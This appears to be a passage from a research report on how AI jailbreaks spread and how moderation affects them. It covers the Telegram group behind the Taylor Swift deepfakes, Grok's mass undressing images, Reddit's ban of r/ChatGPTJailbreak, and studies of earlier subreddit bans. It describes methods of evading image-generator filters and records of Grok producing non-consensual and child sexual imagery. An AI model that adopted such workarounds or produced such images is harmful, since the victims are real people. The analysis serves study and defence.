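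The interviewees also learned things that are harder to pass on than a prompt. One described a feel for what a model can and can't do, which helped them make "snap judgments" about which techniques would work. Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques often go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. Someone who has learned a strategy can therefore adapt when a model update stops a copied prompt from working. Most of the interviewees kept no orderly records, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots and blog posts.

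Much of the work was solitary. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attempt, and one described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. They seem to have taken ideas from other people and then worked out the details alone, so it is hard to label a jailbreak as either learned or invented.

One interviewee made jailbreaking a game by challenging friends and family to get a model to say forbidden things. The interviewee recruited these beginners through personal ties, leaving no public trace that a moderator could have acted on.

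The researchers' recruitment method limits what the interviews can show. They first approached the people who took part most in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped at 28 people, when further interviews were adding little new. The interviewees' occupations varied, and included professors, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. But the group was overwhelmingly male, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to talk.

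This is a sensible way to find people with a rare skill, but it almost guarantees that the results will show a community. Someone who jailbreaks alone, or only in a closed group, would not have stood out in public discussions. Asking interviewees for more names also adds their acquaintances to the sample, which may make the scene look more closely connected than it was. Most of the interviewees created jailbreaks, so their habits are a poor guide to how an office worker or a teenager learns to use one.

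Inie and colleagues avoided exact counts in most of their findings. "Many" means between 7 and 13 interviewees, and "some" means 4 to 6. They wanted to map the ways people attack models, so unusual habits interested them as much as common ones. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate what percentage of people learned from friends. The scene has also changed a lot since January 2023, when a dozen people on Twitter could seem like most of it.

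### What people said when asked where they learned

The most direct way to compare the routes is to ask people who have used a jailbreak where they got it. Grosse and Ebert asked about motives, but the questions they describe do not cover where people learned to jailbreak.

A survey of young Americans did ask about sources, though for a different kind of tool. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports answers from 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, whom the child-protection organisation surveyed in the autumn of 2024. Two per cent, or 24 people, said they had used technology to make a fake nude image of someone else. Thorn asked them how they had learned about the websites, platforms or apps they used, and they could give more than one answer:

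| How they learned about the tool | Share of the 24 |
|---|---|
| Social media platform | 71% |
| Search engine | 53% |
| Someone shared a direct link | 25% |
| Not sure or don't remember | 5% |

Respondents cited social media and search much more often than direct links. The quarter who cited direct links were about six of 24 people, so sampling error alone would allow a true figure of roughly 12% to 45%. The answers also don't cleanly separate public from private channels. A direct link may have come from a best friend or from a stranger in a Discord server, while a friend's message on Snapchat could easily count as social media. The share who learned from personal contacts could therefore be lower or higher than 25%.

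Friends can also influence someone's decision to use a tool without supplying it. When Thorn asked the same 24 people why they had made the images, some mentioned pressure or influence from friends, and one had done it on a dare. Someone like that may find the app through a search engine, so asking only where they learned of it would miss the friend's influence.

Undressing tools are also much easier to find in public than most jailbreaks, because companies advertise them. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the online-harms research organisation ISD, counted more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. ISD also found the apps easily in Google's and Apple's app stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them, apparently because the stores had acted. Usually nobody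 pays to advertise a free jailbreak, so personal contacts may well matter more for spreading jailbreaks than for spreading undressing apps.

People have also become less likely to come across a jailbreak by accident on at least one large public forum. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), jailbreak prompts or techniques featured in 3.8% of the subreddit's posts in March 2023 and in 0.4% late in the period studied. The drop doesn't show that people moved to private channels, since they may have taken such posts to the subreddit devoted to jailbreaks or posted much more about other things.

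None of these sources measures what share of jailbreak users learned from a friend, a colleague or a member of their group, so any claim that most people learn from public posts, or from private contacts, is a guess.

### Simple and complex contagion

Experiments on how other things spread between people can improve the guess. Sociologists call it a simple contagion when one contact is usually enough to pass something on, as with a disease or a piece of news. In a complex contagion, people usually need to see several of their contacts do something before they do it too.

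The two patterns favour different kinds of social network. News travels quickly through weak ties, the acquaintances who connect one circle of friends to another, because they bring each circle information it doesn't already have. But people who need encouragement from several contacts are more likely to get it in a tight cluster, where those contacts also know each other.

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the second idea by building the networks from scratch. Centola recruited 1,528 participants from health websites and gave each an anonymous profile and either six or eight "health buddies". Participants could not talk to their buddies, but when one joined a particular online health forum, their buddies got an email inviting them to join. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement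 anyone received.

Centola randomly assigned people either to a network where their buddies tended to be buddies with each other or to one where links ran at random across the whole population, so people's circles hardly overlapped. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies, and Centola ran six such pairs for three weeks each.

On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38.26% in the random ones. The behaviour also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and a third increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

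Two years later, a much larger experiment found that information spread mostly through weak ties. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, studied 253 million Facebook users over seven weeks in 2010. When a user's friend shared a link, the researchers randomly chose whether to hide it from that user's news feed. They then compared how often users shared links they had seen in the feed with how often they shared links the researchers had hidden.

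Users who could see the link shared it 0.191% of the time, and users it was hidden from shared it 0.025% of the time. After adjusting for repeated observations of the same links, the researchers estimated that users who could see a link were 7.37 times as likely to share it. The second group shows how much sharing would have happened anyway. Friends visit the same websites, so two people may share the same article without influencing each other. Without that comparison, researchers can easily mistake similar habits for influence, and those who trace jailbreaks by their first appearance on each platform run the same risk.

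Individually, close friends had more influence than weak ties. Among people who saw a link in their feed, those who had recently received three comments from the friend who shared it were 2.83 times as likely to share it as those who had received none. But weak ties accounted for most of the total spread because people have so many of them. This was true even though the researchers counted a tie as strong after a single interaction in three months.

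The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because sharing a link takes a second, while joining a forum takes some effort and a reason to do it. Bakshy and colleagues likewise attribute the simple contagion in their data to how easy it is to pass on information, and contrast this with behaviour that is harder to adopt. Their experiment also did not alter private Facebook messages, so it cannot show how much people influence each other there.

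### Which pattern fits jailbreaks

Neither experiment involved jailbreaks, so everything that follows is inference. "Jailbreaking" also covers several activities that probably spread in different ways.

A finished prompt that anyone can paste should spread like news, because people need to see it only once, can try it in a minute, and lose almost nothing if the model refuses. Acquaintances, strangers and search results should therefore matter more in total than close friends, as they did on Facebook. Removing a popular public post has the best chance of reducing use when the prompt is of this kind and is too hard for most readers to reinvent.

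Learning to write and adapt jailbreaks, unlike pasting them, takes practice and, for many people, advice from someone better at it. Members of cybercrime forums report that jailbreaks for the leading models now often stop working within days, which has made the skill more valuable, because users who can only paste need a steady supply of new prompts. Group chats like those Inie and colleagues heard about seem well suited to teaching this skill, though the novices who improvised successfully in 2024 show that coaching isn't always necessary.

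Some uses also feel risky or shameful, such as making a sexual image of an acquaintance or asking for help with a crime. Centola expected people to need more reinforcement for behaviour that is costly, difficult or against existing norms. He was writing about health campaigns, but the same reasoning applies here, because seeing several other people do something makes it look safer and more normal. The few young people who mentioned a dare or pressure from friends fit this pattern. If a person lacks only encouragement, deleting the instructions from public view will not change much while the group stays together.

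Complex contagion can also happen in public. The "buddies" in Centola's experiment were anonymous strangers who never talked to each other, yet people were more likely to accept after several invitations than after one. A public subreddit can provide similar reinforcement when a dozen users reply that a prompt worked for them. A newcomer there gets the jailbreak and the reassurance on one page, then comes back the next week for an updated version. For this kind of use, closing a whole community could plausibly be more effective than deleting its posts one at a time, because it also cuts newcomers off from the people who make jailbreaking seem normal and help them keep going.

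## The Telegram group behind the Taylor Swift images and the Grok workarounds

A Telegram group whose members make sexual images of real women without their consent is one of the few jailbreak-sharing communities that a journalist has followed for years. In January 2024 the technology news site 404 Media found fake images of the singer Taylor Swift there. Two years later its reporter Emanuel Maiberg was still reading what seems to be the same group, and members were trading ways around the safeguards of Grok, the chatbot built into X. Both times the images caused a public scandal, and the companies behind the tools changed them. One member concluded that people should use a working method only in private.

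### From Telegram to X in January 2024

On Wednesday 24 January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Swift spread widely on X. One post had more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts by the time X suspended the account behind it, about 17 hours after the post went up. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites these figures from The Verge. NBC New York gave a lower count, 27 million views in 19 hours, for what appears to be the same account. By the time of the suspension, other users had copied the images, and X was showing "Taylor Swift AI" among its trending topics in some regions.

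404 Media had seen exactly the same images in the Telegram group a day earlier. The group's members used at least one mainstream tool, Microsoft Designer, a free service that makes images from written descriptions. After the posts on X went viral, members joked that the attention could get the group shut down.

Microsoft prohibited such images and Designer had filters against them, so making them generally took a jailbreak. Ben Decker, founder of the threat intelligence firm Memetica, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024) that commenters on anonymous message boards had been discussing how to get past image generators' safeguards, especially Designer's.

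By the following Monday X had blocked searches for Swift's name, which it called a temporary precaution, but users could get around the block by slightly changing the query. Decker thought it was a stopgap, the simplest thing a platform can do when it can't be sure it has found every copy. According to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*, the flood of images lasted for days and slowed only after the block. The block may well have helped, but Swift's fans were also reporting accounts and filling X with other pictures of her, and Microsoft was changing Designer at about the same time.

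Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining traction. Microsoft then added further protections, which 404 Media credited to its own reporting in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. These changes applied to everyone who used Designer, including members of the Telegram group who had never posted on X, but did not affect the images already in circulation.

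### Telegram or 4chan?

Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the images to 4chan, an open message board. For weeks, users there had held daily competitions to find words that would get past the filters of popular image generators, so they could make sexual images of famous women. Graphika said the Swift images appeared on 4chan in early January, moved to Telegram and then reached X (The Star, *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says*, 2024). Decker separately found that one of the images was online by 6 January, 18 days before they went viral.

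NBC New York noted that the images also carried the watermark of a website that had published fake nudes of celebrities for years. The site could have added its watermark to images made elsewhere, or someone could have faked it, so the watermark can't establish where the images originated.

The Telegram and 4chan accounts are easy to reconcile. 404 Media saw the images on Telegram the day before they spread widely on X, which is good evidence of how they reached X but little evidence of where they had circulated earlier. 404 Media soon named both 4chan and a Telegram channel as the source.

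It matters whether Telegram or 4chan came first. If members of the Telegram group invented the method and made the images, moderators of public posts had nothing to remove until 24 January, and the case is a good example of private origin. If both the method and the images began on 4chan, anyone, including Microsoft, could have read about them for more than two weeks before that date. 4chan is the more likely origin because it has the earlier dates, although an older copy in someone's direct messages would have left no trace.

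Even a public origin would not have guaranteed that a moderator stepped in. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that 4chan takes pride in not following normal rules of behaviour. The practical benefit of the competitions being public was that companies could watch the attacks on their filters and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

The Telegram group was probably not fully private either. Popular Science and the Columbia Journalism Review both call it a private channel, but a journalist was able to read it.

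Both accounts also trace images, and someone could repost a picture of Swift on X without knowing how its maker had got it out of Designer. The 45 million views are therefore a measure of the harm to Swift, but a very poor guide to how many people learned a jailbreak. Viewers did learn that such pictures were possible, and they could find out which tool to try from many news reports.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

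On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced that users could edit images on the platform with Grok. They did not need the poster's permission. According to the timeline in Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, requests to undress women and girls rose sharply in the last days of the month. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They had two AI models classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

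The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, estimated just over three million sexualized images from a random sample of 20,000. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. It estimated that more than 23,000 of the images showed children, based on 101 found in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group did not look at the prompts and couldn't separate altered photos of real people from invented ones. Some of the real people had consented. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* describes adult performers asking Grok to undress them in their own pictures to attract attention.

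Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI), watched Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

Most of this probably took no jailbreak, because Grok often did what users plainly asked. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. The researchers had searched by keyword, which favours repetitive requests, but the amount of copying is still striking.

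Users could also learn from one another very easily, without an invitation to a group. People typed their requests in public replies and Grok answered in public, so anyone reading could see which wording worked. The Guardian, citing a PhD researcher's sample of roughly 500 posts, reported that users also coached one another on prompts.

Maiberg had been following the Telegram community for "a couple of years" by then, according to Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*. Its members had used Designer in 2024 and were now sharing exploits for Grok. Based on their posts, Maiberg expected the problem with Grok to get much worse before it got better. In between, similar communities had moved on to video. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* describes hobbyists writing guides for the new video tools, as others had done for image generators.

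The Telegram group carried its experience with workarounds from one product to the next, but nobody has shown that it started the flood of images on X. The timing suggests that the new editing button and Musk's post did. X users with almost no skill then produced millions of images in nine days.

### What X changed

X first went after its users. On 3 January its safety team said that it removed illegal material and suspended the accounts responsible, and warned of legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the company had announced no change to Grok itself. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

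On 9 January X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues, who date the change to 8 January, found that it greatly reduced the number of images. The restriction did not make Grok refuse any kind of request, so the drop suggests that many of the images had come from people who would not pay for a subscription, though the fad may also have been fading. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom many users had targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved already paid, and called the measure "not effective at all".

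The same day, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok. They also found a way to keep abusive posts from being deleted. It gets around the platform's moderation without affecting the model, so it is not a jailbreak. All three methods still worked when CIR published its analysis, and CIR reported them to X.

This test came before X's main restrictions, so it can't show that those restrictions failed. It does suggest that X could easily have found the workarounds itself, since outsiders could find them in a quarter of an hour. An advantage of leaving such techniques in public view for a while and watching them is that the people responsible for stopping them can find them too.

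On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also said it would stop users from generating such images where they are illegal (Associated Press, *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*, 2026). A week later Conger and colleagues found that the account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

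Grok's separate app and website were still producing photorealistic nudes of real people the day after the announcement, according to press reports that Harrison Dupré collected. Their output isn't published unless the user chooses to publish it. According to Pixel Envy, WIRED reviewed about 1,200 links to content made there and found videos far more explicit than anything Grok had made on X.

### Why members want to hide a working technique

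During the flood, one person on Telegram complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts and would ruin it for making fakes. "Should be done in private groups," the person wrote in a message Indicator reproduces.

The complaint was about people using Grok in public. Public use can be enough to get a technique fixed, even if nobody publishes the instructions. Microsoft could see from the Swift images that Designer's filters could be bypassed, and each public Grok reply showed both the request and the result.

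Anyone who uses a technique in public gets a picture and perhaps some attention, but also makes it a little more likely that the provider will notice and respond. If the provider does respond, everyone who relied on the technique loses it. The person posting bears only a small part of that loss, so people will tend to overuse techniques in public. Those who want a technique to last have a reason to keep it within a small group and to press others to be discreet, as members of a Discord server did with the "Anarchy" prompts in 2023.

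Secrecy protects a jailbreak technique less when the provider searches hard for weaknesses, because the provider may find it anyway. But Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). A team that small was unlikely to find many obscure techniques by itself, so a quiet group could expect to keep one for some time. Publicity mattered more, because it drew in journalists and regulators, who found some of the techniques themselves.

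Secrecy is hard to maintain, however, because people share partly to be admired, and a group that wants new ideas has to let in people who may repost what they see. The Swift images were on X a day after 404 Media saw them on Telegram. Anyone who joins such a group to keep a method for themselves depends on every other member not to share it.

The 4chan competitors also had much less reason to be discreet, since the point of their game was to get past the filters. Cristina López G. of Graphika said in the Bloomberg report carried by The Star that such users see new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". On 30 January 2024, after Microsoft had begun changing Designer, people on the board were still requesting images of Swift, though their requests don't show that anyone could still make such images with Designer.

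Hiding a technique also has little point when no provider can block it. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026) reports that 4chan users made sexual images of five female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics. They ran the image models on their own computers and adapted them with small downloadable files, so they no longer needed a jailbreak. López G. presents this partly as a response to tighter restrictions on mainstream tools.

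The complaint on Telegram turned out to be largely right about Grok. Public use did lead to restrictions, which applied first to the account that posted in public. People who followed the advice and used the app or website in private kept a working tool for longer.

### Moderating images and fixing techniques

The companies responded to both episodes in several different ways, which reports often group together as moderation. A platform can remove an image or a post that explains how to make one, but only the tool's provider can change the tool so that the technique stops working. X and xAI, Grok's developer, had the same owner, so one group of companies could do all three.

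| Response | What it acted on | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| X suspends the account behind the most-viewed Swift post, January 2024 | Images | Copies on other accounts; the technique |
| X blocks searches for Swift's name | Access to the images | The images themselves; the technique |
| Microsoft blocks keywords and changes Designer | The technique | Images already posted; other tools |
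| X threatens users who make illegal images, 3 January 2026 | Images and the accounts posting them | What Grok would produce |
| X limits Grok's image tool to subscribers, 9 January 2026 | Who could use Grok on X | The technique, for anyone who paid; Grok's website |
| X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing, 14 January 2026 | The technique, on X | Grok's app and website |

None of these measures targeted posts that explained a technique. X may have deleted some such posts along with the images, but no company seems to have tried removing instructions on purpose. The two episodes therefore don't show how well that works, and they don't prove that public moderation fails against jailbreaks, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

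Speed matters a great deal when the image itself is the harm. The most-viewed Swift post averaged more than 2.5 million views an hour, and X could have prevented many of those views by acting sooner. When someone makes an image in private and sends it to three classmates, moderators have no chance to intervene, so only the AI provider's safeguards could have helped the victim.

CIR argued that X could have blocked much of the abuse by filtering the repeated phrases. That is plausible for users who were copying and pasting, but filtering would have worked less well on the Telegram group, whose members were practised at finding new wording.

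### What became of the group and of Grok

There seems to be no published report that Telegram closed the group. If the community Maiberg was reading in January 2026 was the one from 2024, it was still active two years after its members joked about a shutdown. Telegram has acted on other abusive services after press attention. It removed a bot with more than 150,000 monthly users that made fake sexual videos of real women, but only after 404 Media published *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos*. Closing a group would accomplish less than removing a bot, because the members would keep what they had learned.

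Grok's safeguards improved unevenly over the year. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized deepfakes among hundreds of public links on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that, in the same investigation, researchers said filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about stricter moderation. These complaints are useful evidence because the users try the filters often and have no reason to flatter xAI. Canada's privacy commissioner, however, concluded that xAI had not shown its safeguards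 to be effective.

In July the security firm Mindgard found that a simple jailbreak it had used on ChatGPT also made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Reporters tried the prompt for the Axios article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), and Grok refused repeatedly, though Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually work. A technique that works on two companies' products can still work on one after the other is fixed, which helps explain how a group can keep operating while its tools change.

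X's January measures had not covered the separate Grok chatbot. By October its developer, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped people from generating or viewing pornography in the chatbot, but only in Britain. Ofcom, the British regulator, was by then deciding whether X had met its legal duties. In early December, in the week that an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect, Vergnolle wrote that the European Commission's investigation still had no outcome.

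Researchers have also seen fewer undressing images on X since the winter, probably in part because of the filters. But Grok's app and website keep users' creations private by default, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse stopped and how much moved there.

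## Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak and the measured effects of earlier bans

In December 2025, about two weeks before Grok images flooded X, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a public forum with more than 229,000 members. The ban removed both jailbreak instructions and the place where people discussed them, whereas X and Microsoft acted against images, accounts and tools. Reddit's ban is therefore the closest thing there is to a full-scale test of how well moderating public posts works against jailbreaks.

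Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the ban's effects, but studies of several earlier bans of hateful and extreme communities on Reddit give some idea of what to expect. Two communities that moved to their own websites lost at least half of the people who posted, but had almost as many posts as before.

### The ban of December 2025

r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew quickly from the start. Shen and colleagues noted that it gained 12,800 members in six months, which put it in the top 5% of all subreddits. They gave its membership as about 13,500 in 2023, so it had grown roughly seventeenfold by the time Reddit closed it. It was also an important source of jailbreaks. Of the 1,405 in their collection, 225 came from this subreddit, which is 16% of the total and more than half of what they found on Reddit. Its share in 2025 may have been quite different.

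On 18 December, visitors to r/ChatGPTJailbreak found a notice that Reddit had banned it for breaking Rule 8. PiunikaWeb reported that members had no warning. Rule 8 covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, which doesn't fit a forum about other companies' chatbots well. Some people guessed that Reddit was worried about its data-sharing agreements with AI companies such as OpenAI. X was adding a ban on jailbreaking to its own terms at the time, and PiunikaWeb suggested that the large platforms were coordinating, but gave no evidence of this.

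Reddit may also have banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak because of sexual images. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays a WIRED investigation of a Reddit thread where people exchanged ways of getting Google's Gemini to alter women's clothing in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with a fake image. Reddit's safety team removed both posts after WIRED pointed them out. A spokesperson cited the sitewide rule against intimate images made without consent and said Reddit had banned the subreddit. Mwende does not name the subreddit, but it was almost certainly r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

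If those images were the reason for the ban, the notice would probably have cited the rule against them instead of Rule 8. But Mwende's article appeared within a week of the ban, so WIRED may well have sent Reddit questions beforehand. The motive matters for judging the result because a ban meant to stop Reddit from hosting fake images of women could succeed completely without making jailbreaks any harder to find.

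WIRED also ran limited tests and found that basic plain-English requests could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, so anyone who wanted such a picture had little need for the subreddit. Google told WIRED that it prohibits sexually explicit content and keeps updating its tools. OpenAI said that earlier in the year it had loosened some limits on showing adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but that it forbids altering a person's likeness without consent and bans accounts for making explicit deepfakes.

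### Where the members went

PiunikaWeb reported within hours of the ban that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, which no single company runs. The article included no numbers, and it was published too early to show how many people were still on Discord a month later.

At least one replacement forum opened on the web. Someone registered a domain under the subreddit's name on 20 December, two days after the ban, for a site that runs on Lemmy, free software for hosting Reddit-like forums. Its users discuss ways past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. URLert, a service that profiles websites automatically, classes the site's traffic as low and gives it a popularity rank of about 1.8 million. That is a poor rank for the replacement for a forum of 229,000 people, but it is weak evidence of how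 many members the site has or how much of the old material they reposted. An automated profile also can't establish whether the subreddit's former moderators run the site.

Other members may have started new subreddits or moved to existing ones about AI, as people did after earlier bans, but no one appears to have tracked this. There is also no published count of jailbreak posts on Reddit, Discord or anywhere else before and after 18 December, so claims that the ban worked, or that it only pushed people into private channels, are guesses.

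The ban did at least take the subreddit's archive off Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures that Reddit takes against whole communities. A quarantine hides a subreddit from search and the front page and shows visitors a warning before they enter. A ban closes the subreddit and removes everything posted in it. A quarantine often comes first and gives members time to prepare, but r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members apparently had no such notice, so they had less chance to save old posts or agree on where to meet next. Some copies survive because outside archives had been collecting Reddit posts for years, and researchers had used those archives to gather the subreddit's jailbreaks.

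### Two subreddits banned in 2015

In the summer of 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers followed posts mocking overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the bans had reduced hateful posting on Reddit or only moved it to other subreddits.

The researchers studied all 25,558 people who had posted at least five times in either forum. They paired each with a similar user from related subreddits that Reddit had left open, matching them on account age, number of posts and the points other users had given them. They needed this comparison group because activity across Reddit fell that summer for reasons unrelated to the ban. To measure hate speech, they used software to find the words most typical of the two forums, then kept only those that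 people mostly used hatefully.

After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched counterparts. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. The remaining users posted about as often as expected without a ban, but the gap between their use of hateful words and their counterparts' shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the longer, unfiltered word list, the drop for r/CoonTown was only 59%, so the paper's headline figure of at least 80% depends partly on the choice of list.

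Former members became much more active in other subreddits, including forums about video games and television shows, but the researchers found no significant rise in hateful words there. Some members opened copies of r/fatpeoplehate within days. Reddit banned some of these copies too, and others died out in a few weeks. The original ban might have achieved much less without these later bans, and it is unknown whether Reddit has pursued successors to r/ChatGPTJailbreak as persistently.

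Many users left for other websites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a rival to Reddit where versions of both forums were still active. That is about 7% of the members they studied, and probably an undercount, since people often change usernames when they move. The researchers concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had made these users "someone else's problem", and probably hadn't made the internet as a whole less hateful.

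Reddit had good reason to be satisfied with this result, because it no longer hosted the posts. But when jailbreakers move from Reddit to Discord, their jailbreaks work just as well on an AI company's model, so the company gains only if fewer people find them there.

### The ban of about 2,000 subreddits in 2020

Part of the drop in 2015 followed automatically from the bans. The researchers counted hateful words in all of a user's posts, including those in the banned forums, where nobody could post afterwards. A user who behaved exactly as before everywhere else on Reddit would still have shown a large drop.

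Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoided this by leaving the banned forums out of the comparison. They studied the bans of 29 June 2020, when Reddit changed its rules on hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits at once without suspending their members. Reddit never published the full list, so they reconstructed a list of the 112 that had more than 100 daily users. They identified about 189,000 people who had commented in these forums earlier that year and compared their comments elsewhere on Reddit with those of other users.

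Members of the banned forums used about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit after the ban. This drop is much smaller than in the 2015 study and probably a better estimate of how much people changed their behaviour, although the two studies cover different bans and count different words. The most active members stayed on Reddit. They wrote 10% more comments than before in the remaining subreddits, and in the first weeks they looked for new ones. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no evidence that they rebuilt the banned forums elsewhere on the platform.

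If jailbreakers behave the same way, most of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's active members are still on Reddit and spend more time in its other forums. Moderators of many of those forums don't want jailbreaks, just as moderators of gaming forums in 2015 didn't want abuse of fat people. But a single comment with an invite link can send readers from an ordinary AI forum to a Discord server. Many people could therefore still start looking for jailbreaks on Reddit even if very few remained there.

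### Communities that moved to their own websites

The best evidence about displacement to other sites comes from two communities that each left Reddit as a group. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, whose members believed their looks would keep them from ever finding a partner. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. It stopped most of r/The_Donald's members from posting in February 2020 and banned that forum several months later. Both moved to websites that their own leaders had set up.

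The researchers collected everything posted in each community from 120 days before Reddit acted to 120 days after. The totals below combine posts and comments.

| | r/The_Donald and its website | r/Incels and its website |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted, after | 38,510 (down 52%) | 2,270 (down 87%) |
| Posts and comments, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
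| Posts and comments, after | 2.67 million (down 10%) | 411,000 (up 15%) |

The number of people fell sharply, but the amount they wrote hardly changed over the whole period. The paper reports large falls in posting, of 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels, but those figures measure the drop at the moment of the move, using one line fitted to daily activity before it and another fitted to activity after it. On the fitted lines, r/Incels had about 4,800 posts a day when Reddit banned it, and its website began at about 2,200 and climbed to roughly 4,700 by the end of the four months. Still, the community would probably have grown if it had stayed on Reddit. The r/The_Donald website also recovered, though the researchers think this was largely a reaction to the killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed.

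Newcomers matter most for the spread of jailbreaks, because they have yet to learn one. On the fitted lines, r/Incels was gaining about 225 new posters a day when Reddit banned it, and its website gained about ten a day just after the move. r/The_Donald's decline was smaller, from about 215 to 137. The researchers attribute the loss of activity to losing the reach that Reddit gives any community it hosts, since Reddit users can easily come across a new forum while reading about something else. They recommend that platforms planning to ban a community do so early, before it has gathered members to take with it, but Reddit waited almost three years to ban r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

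The people who moved had been far more active on Reddit than the average member. By matching usernames, the researchers found 8,651 people who had posted on both r/The_Donald and its website, and 286 who had done the same for r/Incels. They typically posted less after the move (by 43% and 31% respectively), so the ban does not seem to have provoked them into posting more. Posts per person went up mainly because the casual members had left. A jailbreak community that shrank in this way would probably keep people like the 28 persistent refiners of 2023 and lose many of those who only copied their prompts.

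The move may also have made one of the communities nastier. Among posts that mentioned r/The_Donald's favourite targets, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42% immediately after the move. r/Incels showed no significant change. The researchers suggest this was because r/The_Donald's members were free of Reddit's moderation for the first time. Something similar could happen with jailbreaks. Reddit deleted the request to undress the woman in the sari as soon as a journalist complained, but the owner of a self-hosted forum might ignore such a complaint.

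Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose these two communities partly because both had moved to public websites. Following members who had scattered across private channels, such as those on Telegram, would have raised further technical and ethical problems. The study therefore excluded moves to private channels, the kind of displacement that matters most for jailbreaks.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

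A messaging company can slow the spread of material in private channels without reading it. WhatsApp can't search for a particular text and delete it, because it encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can see them, but it can limit forwarding. After false rumours spread through the app in Brazil and India, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, down from 20.

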